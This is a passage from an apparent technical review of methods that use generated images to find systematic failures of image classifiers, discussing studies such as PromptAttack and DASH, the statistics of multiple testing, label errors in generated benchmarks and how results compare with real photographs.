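| Fly | 0.48 | Bee | 0.0014 |
| Fly on a flower | 4.11 | Bee | 0.72 |
| Crayfish | 0.93 | Chain-link fence | 0.00047 |
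| Crayfish in a net | 6.31 | Chain-link fence | 1.73 |

ResNet-50 mistook flies for bees 497 times as often when the flies were on flowers. The ratio is so large because it almost never made the mistake otherwise, and it made it in only about 7 of every 1,000 pictures of flies on flowers. Failures of all kinds rose about ninefold with flowers, and mistaking flies for bees accounts for only a fifth of that increase.

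For each prompt, Wiles and colleagues generated pictures until the classifier had made the chosen mistake 20 times. That took 1.4 million pictures of plain flies and 2,800 of flies on flowers, a ratio of 500. A count of 20 has a standard error of about 22%, so the 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 270 to 920, too far above 1 for chance to explain.

Imagen's flies are also unusually easy to recognise. ResNet-50 failed on 4.11% of the generated images of flies on flowers, compared with 8% of ImageNet's own test photographs of flies. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator produces more typical examples. The 4.11% is therefore not an estimate of how often the classifier would fail on photographs of flies on flowers.

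The search can also miss a stronger failure close to the one it finds. For Persian cats it found the green background, but when Wiles and colleagues prompted Imagen for Persian cats walking in the snow, the total failure rate was 8.15%. The classifier also labeled the cats "snow leopard" five times as often as it did with the green background. Imagen seldom puts a Persian cat in snow unless the prompt specifies it, so the search had few such errors to use.

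### Flies that may be bees

Some of the pictures meant to show flies that ResNet-50 classified as bees may be out-of-class images, in which Imagen drew a bee instead of a fly. Wiles and colleagues checked 2,000 pictures generated from plain prompts for 200 classes and found that 3.95% did not show the correct class and 1.45% showed something from the wrong WordNet family. Even 1.45% is higher than all three baseline failure rates in the table, so wrong pictures could account for many of the baseline failures. But the rate for flies may differ from this average, and the check did not cover the longer captions. Counting how many of the 20 pictures that ResNet-50 called bees actually showed bees would have answered the question for flowers.

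Results from other generators are mixed. With 30 DALL·E 2 pictures per prompt, the number classified as bees rose from none to nine when the fly was on a flower. That difference is very unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.002), though DALL·E 2 may itself confuse the two insects. The number of crayfish classified as fences rose from none to four, which is weaker evidence (p ≈ 0.11). With Stable Diffusion, total failures rose from four to 16 for crayfish but only from one to two for flies.

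Photographs avoid the problem of a generator drawing the wrong insect. Wiles and colleagues collected 30 photographs for each of four queries from Google Image Search and required each photograph to contain the named animal. The number of flies classified as bees rose from none to two when the flies were on flowers, and the number of crayfish classified as fences rose from none to four when the crayfish were in nets. Both changes are in the expected direction, but neither is convincing by itself with so few photographs.

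They then ran a larger check on 36 more pairs, each consisting of a class and a mistake, using the first 100 search results for each query and five ResNet-50s. The mistake became more common in six of the pairs. For example, the classifiers mistook 1.1% of robins for hummingbirds, but 10.3% when the query asked for a flying robin. In the other 30 pairs, the classifiers never made the mistake with either query.

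Wiles and colleagues attribute these zeros to having too few photographs. That could plausibly explain rare mistakes, since a 1% failure rate would produce no failures in 100 photographs about 37% of the time. It explains less well the six of the 30 pairs that had failure rates between 12.5% and 75% on generated pictures. ResNet-50 classified 42% of Imagen's white, fluffy feather boas as Maltese dogs, but none of the photographed ones. Either the image search returned boas that didn't fit the description, or Imagen's boas look more like dogs than real ones do.

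### Failures in bulk

The same tools can produce large adversarial test sets. Wiles and colleagues had Flamingo caption the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, generated up to 1,000 pictures from each caption and kept those that a classifier got wrong. This gave 12,332 failures for a ResNet-50 and 9,536 for a ViT-B/16. A second ResNet-50, trained in the same way from a different random start, failed on 78% of the ResNet-50 set, and a second ViT failed on 77% of the ViT set. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21k failed on 39–53% of the ResNet-50 set and 50–61% of the ViT set. As with ImageNet-D, these percentages measure how many errors the models share.

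When Wiles and colleagues added 80% of the failures in the ViT set to the training data, accuracy on the remaining 20% rose from 5.6% to 88.1%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by half a percentage point. They do not say whether they kept pictures from the same caption together when they split the set. If pictures from one caption ended up in both parts, the model may have learned to handle those particular captions and may still fail on new ones.

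### A thousand captions

The risk of chance findings, already present with LANCE's 75 clusters, grows when a search tests thousands of captions. Suppose a classifier fails on 5% of plain pictures, and a program tests 1,000 captions with 100 pictures each, reporting every caption with at least ten failures, twice the baseline. If none of the captions affects the failure rate, each still has a 2.8% chance of reaching ten failures, so the program will report about 28 of them. The worst will probably have 13 or more failures, and it would be easy to think of an explanation even though the result was due to chance.

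Now suppose 20 of the captions are harmful and raise the failure rate to 15%. The program will find about 19 of these, along with 28 of the 980 harmless ones, so more than half of the captions it lists will be harmless.

One remedy is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm, usually 5%, by the number of tests. For 1,000 captions, that leaves 0.005% each, which raises the threshold to 16 failures. Another remedy is to generate 100 new pictures for each of the 47 reported captions and apply the original threshold again. The table compares the expected results.

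| Rule | Harmful captions reported (of 20) | Harmless captions reported (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 failures in 100 pictures | 19 | 28 |
| 16 failures in 100 pictures | 9 | Fewer than 0.1 |
| 10 failures, then 10 more in 100 new pictures | 18 | 0.8 |

The stricter threshold misses more than half of the harmful captions. Testing on new pictures removes nearly all the false captions and loses only one real one, and it takes only 4,700 pictures beyond the original 100,000. It also gives a fairer estimate of each failure rate, because the program did not use the new pictures to choose the captions. A researcher who rewords a caption after seeing the new results needs another set of pictures.

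Wiles and colleagues did a check of this kind for their two strongest results, repeating the comparison in ten new runs for each prompt. The p-values were 0.00015 for flies on flowers and 0.00006 for crayfish in nets. Because both captions had already been chosen and the pictures were new, these results don't have to pass the Bonferroni threshold for 1,000 captions, which is 0.00005. Neither would pass it.

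Testing a suspected failure on a second set of generated images can only rule out chance. If Imagen produces bees on flowers when prompted for flies, it will do so again in the second set, and the false failure will pass the test.

*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) gives an example using simple computer-drawn shapes, where the true cause of the classifier's failures is known. The method uses no language model. It varies several properties of the pictures according to a plan and calculates an F-value for each property. The F-value is the variation in the classifier's loss between pictures with different values of the property, divided by the variation among pictures with the same value. The method then applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, a slightly less strict version of the Bonferroni correction.

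In one experiment, Sarkar trained a classifier on shapes with two planted biases. Each kind of shape always appeared in its own range of horizontal positions, and the training images covered only a few orientations. The test detected both biases, but it also found significant effects of size and vertical position, which were not planted. These effects may well be real, since small shapes are harder to recognise.

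Another experiment used a faulty generator that made shapes 30% larger whenever it drew them in a rough style. The F-values were 2.4 for style and 11.4 for size with a correct generator, but 7.1 for style and 3.6 for size with the faulty one. Part of the effect of size appeared as an effect of style, and correcting for multiple tests would not remove this confounding.

### Orange minivans in snowy forests

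A search that starts from plain prompts is limited to what the generator tends to draw. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) measured this limit by generating 40,000 pictures from the prompt "An image of a car" and using CLIP to estimate the share showing each of 100 combinations of colour, background and type of car. An even spread would give each combination 1%, but at least one got less than 0.01%. When the prompts named the combinations, each got more than 0.5%.

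Metzen and colleagues' method, PromptAttack, therefore searches for harmful combinations of attributes listed in advance, which places it halfway between a benchmark and an open-ended search. For minivans, they listed 4 viewpoints, 4 sizes, 13 colours, 6 kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds, including a neutral option for each attribute. That makes 18,720 combinations, so a full test with 16 pictures of each would need about 300,000 pictures.

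Combinatorial testing reduces the number of combinations to test by selecting them so that, for any three attributes, every possible trio of values appears at least once. Colour, weather and background alone have 13 × 6 × 15 = 1,170 trios, so the selection must contain at least that many combinations. Metzen and colleagues needed 1,230 combinations, or 19,680 pictures.

Metzen and colleagues rank the combinations by the classifier's median confidence in a chosen wrong class over the 16 pictures for each combination. A few pictures without a minivan hardly affect the median, but a combination could still produce a false result if most of its pictures lack one. To check the ranking, they altered a CLIP classifier to mistake cars for trucks under particular combinations of attributes. With 16 or more pictures per combination, the method nearly always ranked the planted weakness at or near the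 top.

A ViT-B/16 classified 300 of 1,000 pictures generated from the prompt "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest" as snowplows, although changing one attribute at a time did not mislead it. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are orange and seen in snow more often than minivans are, and that a rear view hides the lack of a plow. The search had used only 16 pictures per combination, so at least 984 of the 1,000 were new, which rules out luck as the explanation.

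Wrong pictures are also unlikely to explain the failures, because another model recognised nearly all the minivans. VGG16 classified 25% of the same pictures as snowplows, and ConvNeXt-B only 1%. However, many pictures don't match the prompt and show the van from the side, so "rear view" may be only part of the reason.

The selection is guaranteed to cover only every trio of values. Its 1,230 combinations are less than 7% of the total, so they might not include a failure that depends on four or five particular values.

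Metzen and colleagues also found 16 photographs of similar scenes in LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images. The classifiers mistook between six and eight of them for snowplows, which supports the finding. But ConvNeXt-B failed on six of the 16 photographs, even though its error rate on the generated pictures was only 1%. The photographs must therefore differ from the generated pictures in ways that affect its predictions. Metzen and colleagues did not compare the results with photographs of ordinary minivans, so the effect of the orange paint and the snow on real images remains unknown.

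In a second search, Metzen and colleagues looked for a harmful error in two models trained on ImageNet-21k. They found descriptions of people by age, sex and region for which one model scored "ape" higher than "homo", the class for humans, on up to 25% of the pictures. They compared only these two scores, so another class may have scored highest in either model. They also note that the pictures for one of the worst descriptions looked much alike, and that the weakness may apply to a narrower group than the description suggests.

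### Generated images as search queries

Metzen and colleagues used photographs only to confirm a result. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) uses generated images to find real ones on the web, and its final collection contains only the real ones. It studies vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture. For example, it looks for images without a dam in which the model reports seeing one.

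A language model, Llama 3.1-70B, first writes 50 prompts for scenes that might cause this mistake. One version of DASH searches for web images with these prompts directly. The other turns each prompt into a generated image and adjusts the image before searching with it. If C is the text encoder's output that guides the diffusion model and q(C) is the resulting image, the program looks for the C that minimises

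−log p_VLM("yes" | q(C)) − log(1 − p_det(dam | q(C)))

The first term is small when the vision-language model assigns a high probability to a dam being in the image. The second is small when a separate object detector assigns a low probability to one, which stops the program from simply drawing a dam. The diffusion model needs only one denoising step, which keeps the compute needed for the optimisation manageable.

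For each query, DASH retrieves 20 similar images from ReLAION-5B, a collection of web images, and keeps those in which the vision-language model reports the object but the detector finds no sign of it. It then retrieves 50 neighbours of each remaining image to check whether the mistake recurs, and groups the images that cause the mistake.

Augustin and colleagues ran DASH on 380 objects and three models and found over 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. These totals combine both versions of DASH and all three models, so they may count some images more than once. For PaliGemma, the generated queries led to 221,700 images and the text queries to 99,300. One version of LLaVA-NeXT wrongly detected dams in pictures of waterfalls, cartoon frogs and bare feet. The language model's prompts had led to the waterfalls, but only the generated queries led to the frogs and feet.

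The images in the clusters do not come from the generator, so generator artifacts can't explain these errors. Wrong labels could still explain them, so Augustin and colleagues inspected ten images for each object. The object was present in 5.2% of the inspected images, and another 7.8% were ambiguous.

Other models made the same mistakes at very different rates, from an average of 11% of the images for Llama 3.2-VL to 60% for a model with a CLIP image encoder. Part of the difference comes from how readily a model answers "yes". Of the three LLaVA-NeXT versions Augustin and colleagues compared, the one that made the most mistakes was also the best at reporting objects that were there.

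DASH keeps only the images that mislead the model, so its 950,000 images do not give a failure rate. Reporting the share of retrieved neighbours that caused the mistake would have shown how reliably each kind of scene causes it. The benchmark made from these images, DASH-B, is also selected for failures. Its 1,341 images without the object had all misled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL, and two people checked each one. GPT-4o-mini, which took no part in the selection, correctly answered "no" for 76.7% of them.

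### Language models that run the experiments

In DASH, the language model proposes scenes but never sees the results. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs the whole investigation. It proposes an attribute that a vision model may rely on, writes code to generate or edit pictures, reads the vision model's scores and revises its explanation. A second copy of Claude then writes prompts for new pictures with and without the attribute. If the scores for the two sets are too similar, the agent starts another round, up to ten in total. In one case, the agent first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by their educational settings, but the results from the new pictures suggested that the cue was a child playing with the bear.

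Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models with planted weaknesses, such as a bus detector that gives lower scores to buses that aren't red. For the stronger weaknesses, a language model acting as judge preferred the agent's descriptions to those of three other methods in about 60% of comparisons. The agent found both attributes in four out of five cases when a model required them together, but in only one out of five when either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding one.

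In tests on ordinary models, the agent reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Both are plausible guesses, but the agent did less well when the planted weakness contradicted common associations, as with an apron detector that responded only to men in aprons. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues suggest that the language model's prior associations limit the hypotheses it generates.

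Testing each explanation on new pictures is good practice, but repeating the test until an explanation passes brings back the multiple-testing problem. Suppose a check uses 20 pictures, and a worthless explanation predicts each score as high or low with 50% accuracy. It will get at least 14 right in 5.8% of checks. Over ten rounds with a different worthless explanation each time, the chance that at least one reaches 14 is 45%. Most runs ended after two to four rounds, which puts the chance at 11% to 21%. Testing the agent's final answer on a newly generated set of pictures would avoid the problem.

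A limited search in October 2026 found related systems but no newer one that carries out this whole cycle for image classifiers. *FuzzingRL* (2026) applies fuzz testing to vision-language models. Fuzz testing runs software on many varied inputs to find ones that make it fail, and *FuzzingRL* automatically varies queries to find inconsistent answers across 24 kinds of skill. *UNMASK* (2026) is closer in method but tests text classifiers. It uses a language model to read training examples without their labels and propose superficial patterns that a classifier might use as shortcuts, then tests whether the classifier does so by making counterfactual edits.

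Along with each pattern, the language model in *UNMASK* writes a short true-or-false expression that a computer can run on any text to determine exactly whether it contains the pattern. There is no such expression for "a fly on a flower", so an image search needs a person or another model to judge whether a picture fits its description.

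## Do the labels still hold? Human checks and automatic filters

A generated picture gets its label from the prompt, and an edited photograph keeps its original label. In both cases the label comes before the picture, so it is wrong if the generator leaves the object out, as with the picture of a swimming pool that had no bench.

The object may also merge with its surroundings, as when heavy snow leaves only a mound, or lose its defining features. Dünkel and colleagues' instructions for annotators include pictures of a ladybug without black dots and a shape meant to be a saxophone. An edit can also turn one object into another. Prabhu and colleagues found a photograph labelled "space bar" in which LANCE had changed the typewriter into a stapler, which has no space bar. In another case the problem was the caption, which asked for a purple howler monkey, although real ones are almost always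 black or red. Whether that animal still belongs to the class depends on how one defines the class.

Labels fail more often as the requested change gets stronger. Dünkel and colleagues generated 24,000 pictures of 100 classes with increasing amounts of snow or cartoon style. They dropped the series that were unconvincing or misclassified even without the shift, which left about 17,800 pictures. They accepted those that matched the class name well and that classifiers recognised, and two people looked at each of the remaining 2,700 or so. The table shows the share of pictures at each scale that did not clearly show their class, calculated from the counts in the paper.

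| Scale | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class not clearly shown (%) | 0.4 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 15.8 | 28.9 |

Some of these pictures were partly recognisable, but without filtering, a perfect classifier could still appear to lose up to 29 points at the largest scale.

### What the human checks asked

Four of the benchmarks come with a human check, but the percentages are hard to compare because the researchers asked different questions.

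| Benchmark | Judges | Pictures | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D | 679 crowd workers | A sample of 4,835 | Can you recognise the object, or could it be used as one? | 91.09% agreement |
| LANCE | 15 respondents | 50 of 781 | Is the original label still plausible? | 95% yes |
| ImageNet* | Crowd workers, 5 per grid | Grids of 48 | Which pictures show the class? | Chosen more often than web images |
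| CNS-Bench | 7 people, 2 per picture | 300 of 192,168 | Class, partly class or not the class? | 1% not the class |

For ImageNet-D, graduate students checked the pictures first, and Zhang and colleagues then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Ten workers judged each picture. Every task of up to 20 pictures contained hidden tests: a picture that clearly showed the class, one that clearly did not, and two that appeared twice to check that the worker answered consistently. The researchers discarded the responses of anyone who failed a test. The negative test was easy. In the paper's example, a worker asked about chairs sees a ladle, so someone who says yes to anything vaguely like a chair would still pass.

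Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the 91.09% is agreement with the label or agreement among the workers. Either way, the other 9% is not the rate of wrong labels. If one worker in ten rejected nearly every picture, agreement would be about 90% even with every label correct. Agreement would also be about 90% if all ten workers rejected a tenth of the pictures.

The researchers asked workers about an object's function because a familiar object may look strange in an unusual material. But two ImageNet classes can share a function. A coffee mug can serve as a measuring cup, so a worker might accept a picture of a mug under the label "measuring cup". A classifier that labeled the picture "coffee mug" would then be right, but the test would count an error.

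Prabhu and colleagues also used a lenient standard, since a plausible label can still be wrong. Their sample is small as well. If the 5% corresponds to two or three wrong pictures out of 50, the rate among all 781 could be from about 1% to 16%.

In the ImageNet* study, Vendrow and colleagues showed workers a grid of 48 pictures and asked them to select every one that showed, for example, a golden retriever. The selection frequency of a picture is the share of workers who chose it. Because workers overlook some valid pictures, the study included real ImageNet photographs as a control. If workers chose real golden retrievers 90% of the time and generated ones 85% of the time, only the 5-point gap, not the full 15% left unselected, would suggest errors by the generator. Workers selected the ImageNet* pictures more often than images from the Bing search engine or the LAION web collection, and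 filtering raised the frequency further. The other three checks include no reported comparison with real photographs.

Only the CNS-Bench check gives a direct error rate for a finished benchmark. A picture counted as an error if at least one annotator marked it "not the class". Annotators could also choose "partly class" when they recognised some features of the object but were unsure, and this did not count as an error. Three of the 300 pictures were errors, a rate of 1% (95% interval about 0.2% to 2.9%).

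The rate of wrong labels may be higher than average among the strongest shifts. Each of the six scales makes up a sixth of the benchmark, so a random sample of 300 should contain about 50 pictures from scale 2.5. If all three errors were among those 50, the rate at that scale would be 6%. Wrong labels would then account for about 5 of the 18 points that ResNet-50 loses at scale 2.5.

### Filters that replace the annotator

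Hundreds of thousands of pictures are too many to check by hand, so both ImageNet* and CNS-Bench use automatic filters. The simplest one rejects a picture if its CLIP similarity to a caption such as "a photo of a bench" is below a threshold.

Vendrow and colleagues used real photographs to set the class threshold. They measured how similar ImageNet's validation images are to the captions for their classes and set the threshold at the 20th percentile, so a fifth of these photographs would fail. 92.6% of the plain generated pictures passed, so by this measure they match their captions better than the real photographs do. A second threshold checks for the requested change. The researchers inspected a few pictures at several levels of similarity and chose the lowest level at which all of the inspected pictures showed the change.

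CLIP may fail to match a heavily changed object with its name, even when a person can still recognise it. Dünkel and colleagues therefore combine four tests:

1. CLIP's similarity between the picture and "a picture of a fox"
2. CLIP's similarity between the picture and "a picture of a fox in heavy snow"
3. the similarity between CLIP's features for the picture and for its snow-free version
4. the same comparison using features from DINOv2

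They set each threshold so that the test alone rejects more than 90% of the out-of-class pictures. The program removes a picture when at least two of the four tests reject it. The last two tests don't depend on the class name, but they have their own weakness, because thick snow changes a picture's features even if the fox is still in plain view.

On the hand-labelled pictures, the two approaches compare as follows.

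| Filter | Out-of-class pictures removed | Good pictures removed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 90% | 36% | 65% |
| Vote of four tests | 88% | 12% | 88% |

These figures also give a rough estimate of p, the share of out-of-class pictures. CLIP alone decides correctly on a share of 0.90p + 0.64(1 − p), which equals 0.65 when p is about 4%, though rounding allows anything up to 8%. At 4%, out-of-class pictures make up about 0.6% of what remains after either filter, which fits the 1% in the human check. The vote of four tests therefore leaves the labels about as clean as CLIP alone does, while discarding a third as many good pictures.

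### Why losing good pictures matters

A filter can remove good pictures that are also hard for the classifier. A fox half hidden by snow, for example, is hard to match with the word "fox" and hard to classify for the same reason. Removing good pictures at random would only shrink the test set, but removing the hard ones also makes it easier.

Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of plain pictures and 800 of 1,000 valid pictures with snow, so the true drop is 10 points. A filter removes 360 of the snow pictures, including 120 of the 200 that the classifier got wrong. The classifier gets 560 of the remaining 640 right, or 87.5%. The measured drop is therefore 2.5 points, a quarter of the true drop, even though every remaining label is correct.

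Dünkel and colleagues saw this bias in their data. ResNet-50's accuracy fell less on the pictures that passed the CLIP filter than on those that people had judged valid. When four tests voted on which pictures to keep, the drop was close to that on the human-validated pictures. With no filter, accuracy was much lower because pictures that didn't match their labels counted as errors.

Filtering can also distort comparisons between shifts, because it removes far more pictures for some shifts than for others. The table shows the share of ImageNet* pictures that passed the filters for some of the 23 shifts.

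| Change | Pictures kept (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 92.6 |
| In bright sunlight | 89.9 |
| In the grass | 80.3 |
| In the snow | 73.2 |
| At night | 61.1 |
| In the rain | 48.3 |
| Orange | 41.0 |
| Embroidery | 33.0 |
| With a person | 29.9 |

The plain pictures only had to pass the class test, while the others had to pass both tests. A low pass rate can mean that the generator left out the requested condition, that it lost the object, or that CLIP gave a good picture a low similarity score. The filter removed more than half of the rain pictures. If most of those showed no rain, it was right to remove them, but if many showed a dog obscured by heavy rain, the benchmark understates how much rain harms classifiers.

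A modest amount of human labelling can correct for this. In the snow example, suppose people check a random 100 of the 360 discarded pictures and find that all are valid and the classifier recognises 67. The estimate for the full set is then 0.64 × 87.5 + 0.36 × 67, or about 80%, which matches the true value. In practice, some discarded pictures would be invalid, and the annotators would remove them before calculating the classifier's accuracy.

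### Wrong labels among selected failures

A small share of wrong labels can become a large one when researchers keep only the pictures that models fail on. Suppose 100 of 10,000 generated pictures have the wrong label, and a model fails on all 100 and on 5% of the other 9,900. Of the 595 pictures it fails on, 16.8% have the wrong label, compared with 1% of the original 10,000.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, writes the relation as

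θ = π · c / f

where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c is the share of wrongly labelled images that survive the selection, f is the share of all images that survive, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the survivors. In the example, π is 1%, c is 1 and f is 5.95%. A stricter selection reduces f. If several models all had to fail, and only 1% of the valid pictures passed that test, half of the survivors would have wrong labels.

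Guo measured this effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which people have relabelled twice. According to the newer relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong.

| Selection | Photographs kept (%) | Wrong labels among them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 11.1 |
| One ResNet-50 fails | About 25 | 28 |
| ImageNet-D's four-model rule | 10.8 | 41.4 |
| All 66 supervised classifiers fail | 3.8 | 61 |

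With ImageNet-D's rule, the formula gives a c of about 0.4. At least one of the four models also predicted the wrong label for the other 60% of the wrongly labelled photographs, so the assumption that models fail on every wrong label is pessimistic. Setting c to 0.4 lowers the share in the worked example from 16.8% to 7.5%.

CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 11.09% in the control that Zhang and colleagues ran on ordinary photographs, some of which must have had wrong labels. If 41.4% of the labels were wrong, as in Guo's version of the selection, and CLIP's answer never matched a wrong label, its accuracy on the correctly labelled photographs would be 11.09 / 0.586, or 18.9%. Any match with a wrong label would lower that figure, which is already below CLIP's 21.90% on ImageNet-D. Selection alone can therefore produce scores as low as ImageNet-D's on correctly labelled photographs with no unusual backgrounds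 or materials.

None of this measures the accuracy of the labels in the released ImageNet-D, which people checked after the images were selected. Such checks have had mixed success elsewhere. For ImageNet-A, annotators selected clear pictures of single objects from those a ResNet-50 had failed on, and Guo reports that 10% of the labels are wrong, about the same as in ImageNet. ImageNet-Hard, another set of photographs selected for failure, had 2,280 images with debatable labels removed, but 32% of its remaining images from ImageNet have no correct label.

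At current ImageNet-D scores, a few wrong labels would make little difference. If 5% of the labels were wrong, removing those images would raise CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy from 21.9% to about 23.1%. Wrong labels would matter more for a future model that scored 90%, since they might account for half of its errors.

### Wrong labels and LANCE's drops

The drops on LANCE are so small that wrong labels could explain much of them. Suppose a model recognises 80% of the original photographs, the edits have no real effect on it, and 5% of the edited images no longer show their class. If the model gets all of those wrong, its accuracy falls to 0.95 × 80 = 76%, an apparent loss of 4 points due only to the labels. The table shows the same calculation for each model that Prabhu and colleagues tested.

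| Model | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Measured drop (points) | Possible loss from 5% wrong labels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.42 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.42 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| CLIP | 56.25 | 8.0 | 2.8 |

Wrong labels could account for all of ConvNeXt's drop and about a third of CLIP's. Their actual effect may be smaller, because a classifier can still give the original label when the object is gone. This is especially likely here because the test uses classes for which classifiers rely heavily on the surroundings. For example, a model may label an image of huskies in harness "dog sled" whether or not it contains a sled. But the 5% estimate for wrong labels is uncertain. For a model with 80% accuracy, the loss would be less than a point if 1% of labels were wrong, and nearly 13 points if 16% were.

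The errors do not seem to come mainly from the captions. Prabhu and colleagues checked the caption filter by hand on 500 edits and found that it had caught 98.4% of those that would have changed the label. The image editor then introduced other errors, such as the stapler.

Wrong labels may also affect the comparison between kinds of edit. Label consistency was 99% for adjectives, 97% for subjects, 94% for objects and 93% for both backgrounds and image domains. Edits to backgrounds and domains also changed the classifiers' confidence most. But with only ten images of each kind, the differences in consistency could easily be due to chance. Prabhu and colleagues inspected all 781 images for stereotypes, and could have settled the question by also recording whether each image still showed its class.

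### Vision-language models as label checkers

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 replace the human annotator with a vision-language model. *SafeFix* (2025) uses two such models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA, to check whether the object in each generated picture has the requested attribute and belongs to the labelled class. It keeps only the pictures that pass both checks. These pictures serve as training data, where an occasional wrong label does less harm than in a test.

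A checker can err by accepting a wrong picture or rejecting a good one. *VisionFoundry* (2026) separates these errors in a manual audit that sorts pictures by whether the generator drew the right thing and whether the checking model accepted the result. Counts of all four combinations from a random sample would be enough to calculate both error rates.

The few published figures suggest that these models cannot yet replace people. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (Pang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four models label existing test sets, using the first 100 images of each. The score is the share of correct labels that a model gives, with a small penalty for giving many. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the models scored between 0.65 and 0.82, while the original labels scored 0.975. On ImageNet, the models scored between 0.49 and 0.86, and three of the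 four beat the original labels, which scored 0.57. ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, even if it shows several objects, and the score falls for every object left out. These figures are therefore not error rates for the simpler question of whether a picture shows a particular object, such as a bench.

Pang and colleagues also found that the models often failed to answer "none" when no class on the list fitted. Qwen chose "reel" when offered five wrong classes for a picture of a porcupine. LLaVA labelled an oak tree "apple" because the setting resembled one where apples grow. A checker that infers objects from their surroundings might accept a picture of huskies on a snowy track as a dog sled, and so miss the kind of mislabelled picture that also misleads classifiers.

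In Guo's more direct comparison, two vision-language models flagged 4.0% of the labels in a sample of ImageNet-A as wrong, while a human annotator who worked without seeing the labels put the rate at 10%. The models missed most of the errors that the annotator found. If a checker caught only 40% of the wrong pictures in a generated set where 4% were wrong, about 2.4% of the remaining pictures would still be wrong, compared with 0.6% after CNS-Bench's vote. A missing object may be easier to notice than a subtle error in ImageNet-A, so the checker could do better on generated pictures, but searches in October 2026 found no measured error rate for that use.

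The kind of edit may also matter. For *From Masks to Pixels and Meaning* (2026), a collection of altered photographs, ten human experts reviewed the images that the model Qwen3 had shortlisted as most convincing. They passed about 90% of the images for most kinds of edit, but only 70% when an object was replaced with one from another class and 55% when an object was removed. The experts judged realism rather than labels, but a checker that has proved reliable for colour changes may still need a separate test for edits that add or remove objects.

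Models can also help identify which pictures people should check. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) audits the items where nearly all models disagree with the label, and uses an error rate from control items to estimate how many of the other labels are wrong. It estimates that nearly one in ten questions has a wrong or ambiguous label in POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in a photograph.

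Dünkel and colleagues sent only the 2,700 harder pictures to annotators, who judged that about 59% of them did not clearly show the class. They accepted the other 15,000 without a human check. Having people check a few hundred of those, chosen at random, would have shown how often the classifiers recognised a class, such as "fox", that people could not see.

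## Do the results hold for real photographs?

Even when every label is right, a classifier can perform differently on generated images than on photographs. A generated image may clearly show a bus in fog but be easier or harder to classify than a photograph of one. Researchers usually want a generated test to predict one of three things: how accurate a classifier will be on photographs, which of several classifiers will do best, or whether a classifier has a particular weakness. A test can predict one of these correctly but not another. The table gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for two classifiers on photographs taken in fog and on two sets of generated images.

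| | Real fog | Generated set 1 | Generated set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, all classes | 70 | 90 | 66 |
| Model B, all classes | 64 | 85 | 68 |
| Model A, buses only | 40 | 88 | 42 |
| Model B, buses only | 62 | 84 | 66 |

Set 1 is better for choosing between the models because it ranks them correctly, though its overall scores are about 20 points too high and it doesn't show that A does poorly on buses. Set 2 is better for finding faults in A because it does show this weakness. Its scores are all within 4 points of the scores on real photographs, but it wrongly ranks B above A.

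Researchers who check their results against photographs have mostly looked for particular weaknesses, as Vendrow and colleagues did with their plates and Wiles and colleagues did with an image search. Checking accuracy or rankings requires many photographs of the unusual condition, which are usually scarce.

### Real fog, rain and snow

Dünkel and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between generated images and real photographs. They used OOD-CV, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of object, with separate test sets for unusual pose, shape, context, texture and weather. They trained a ResNet-50 on its 8,627 training photographs and tested it on the 500 weather photographs. They then used the CNS-Bench method to generate images of the same ten kinds of object in fog, rain and snow, at scales up to 3.

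On the generated pictures, accuracy stayed near 95% up to scale 1.5. It began to fall at scale 2, most in fog, but remained above the accuracy on the photographs. OOD-CV doesn't record the kind of weather, so Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP to sort the photographs by weather. The table gives the results. The appendix doesn't name the classifier, but it was presumably the same ResNet-50.

| Weather | Photographs | Accuracy (%) |
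|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3 |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2 |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5 |
| Unclear | 129 | 66.7 |

At scale 1.5, the generated test therefore overestimated accuracy by 25 to 32 points. Fog was the hardest condition in both sets, but there were only 24 fog photographs, so the true accuracy in fog could be anywhere from about 43% to 79%. There are too few photographs to confirm the order of difficulty.

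Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gap to the photographs, which differ from the training set in more than weather, such as in image quality, size and noise. Some also show only part of the object. The 129 unclear photographs partly support this explanation. CLIP found no definite fog, rain or snow in them, yet accuracy was about as low as on the others, so visible weather may not be the main difficulty. But some may show other kinds of bad weather, or snow that CLIP missed.

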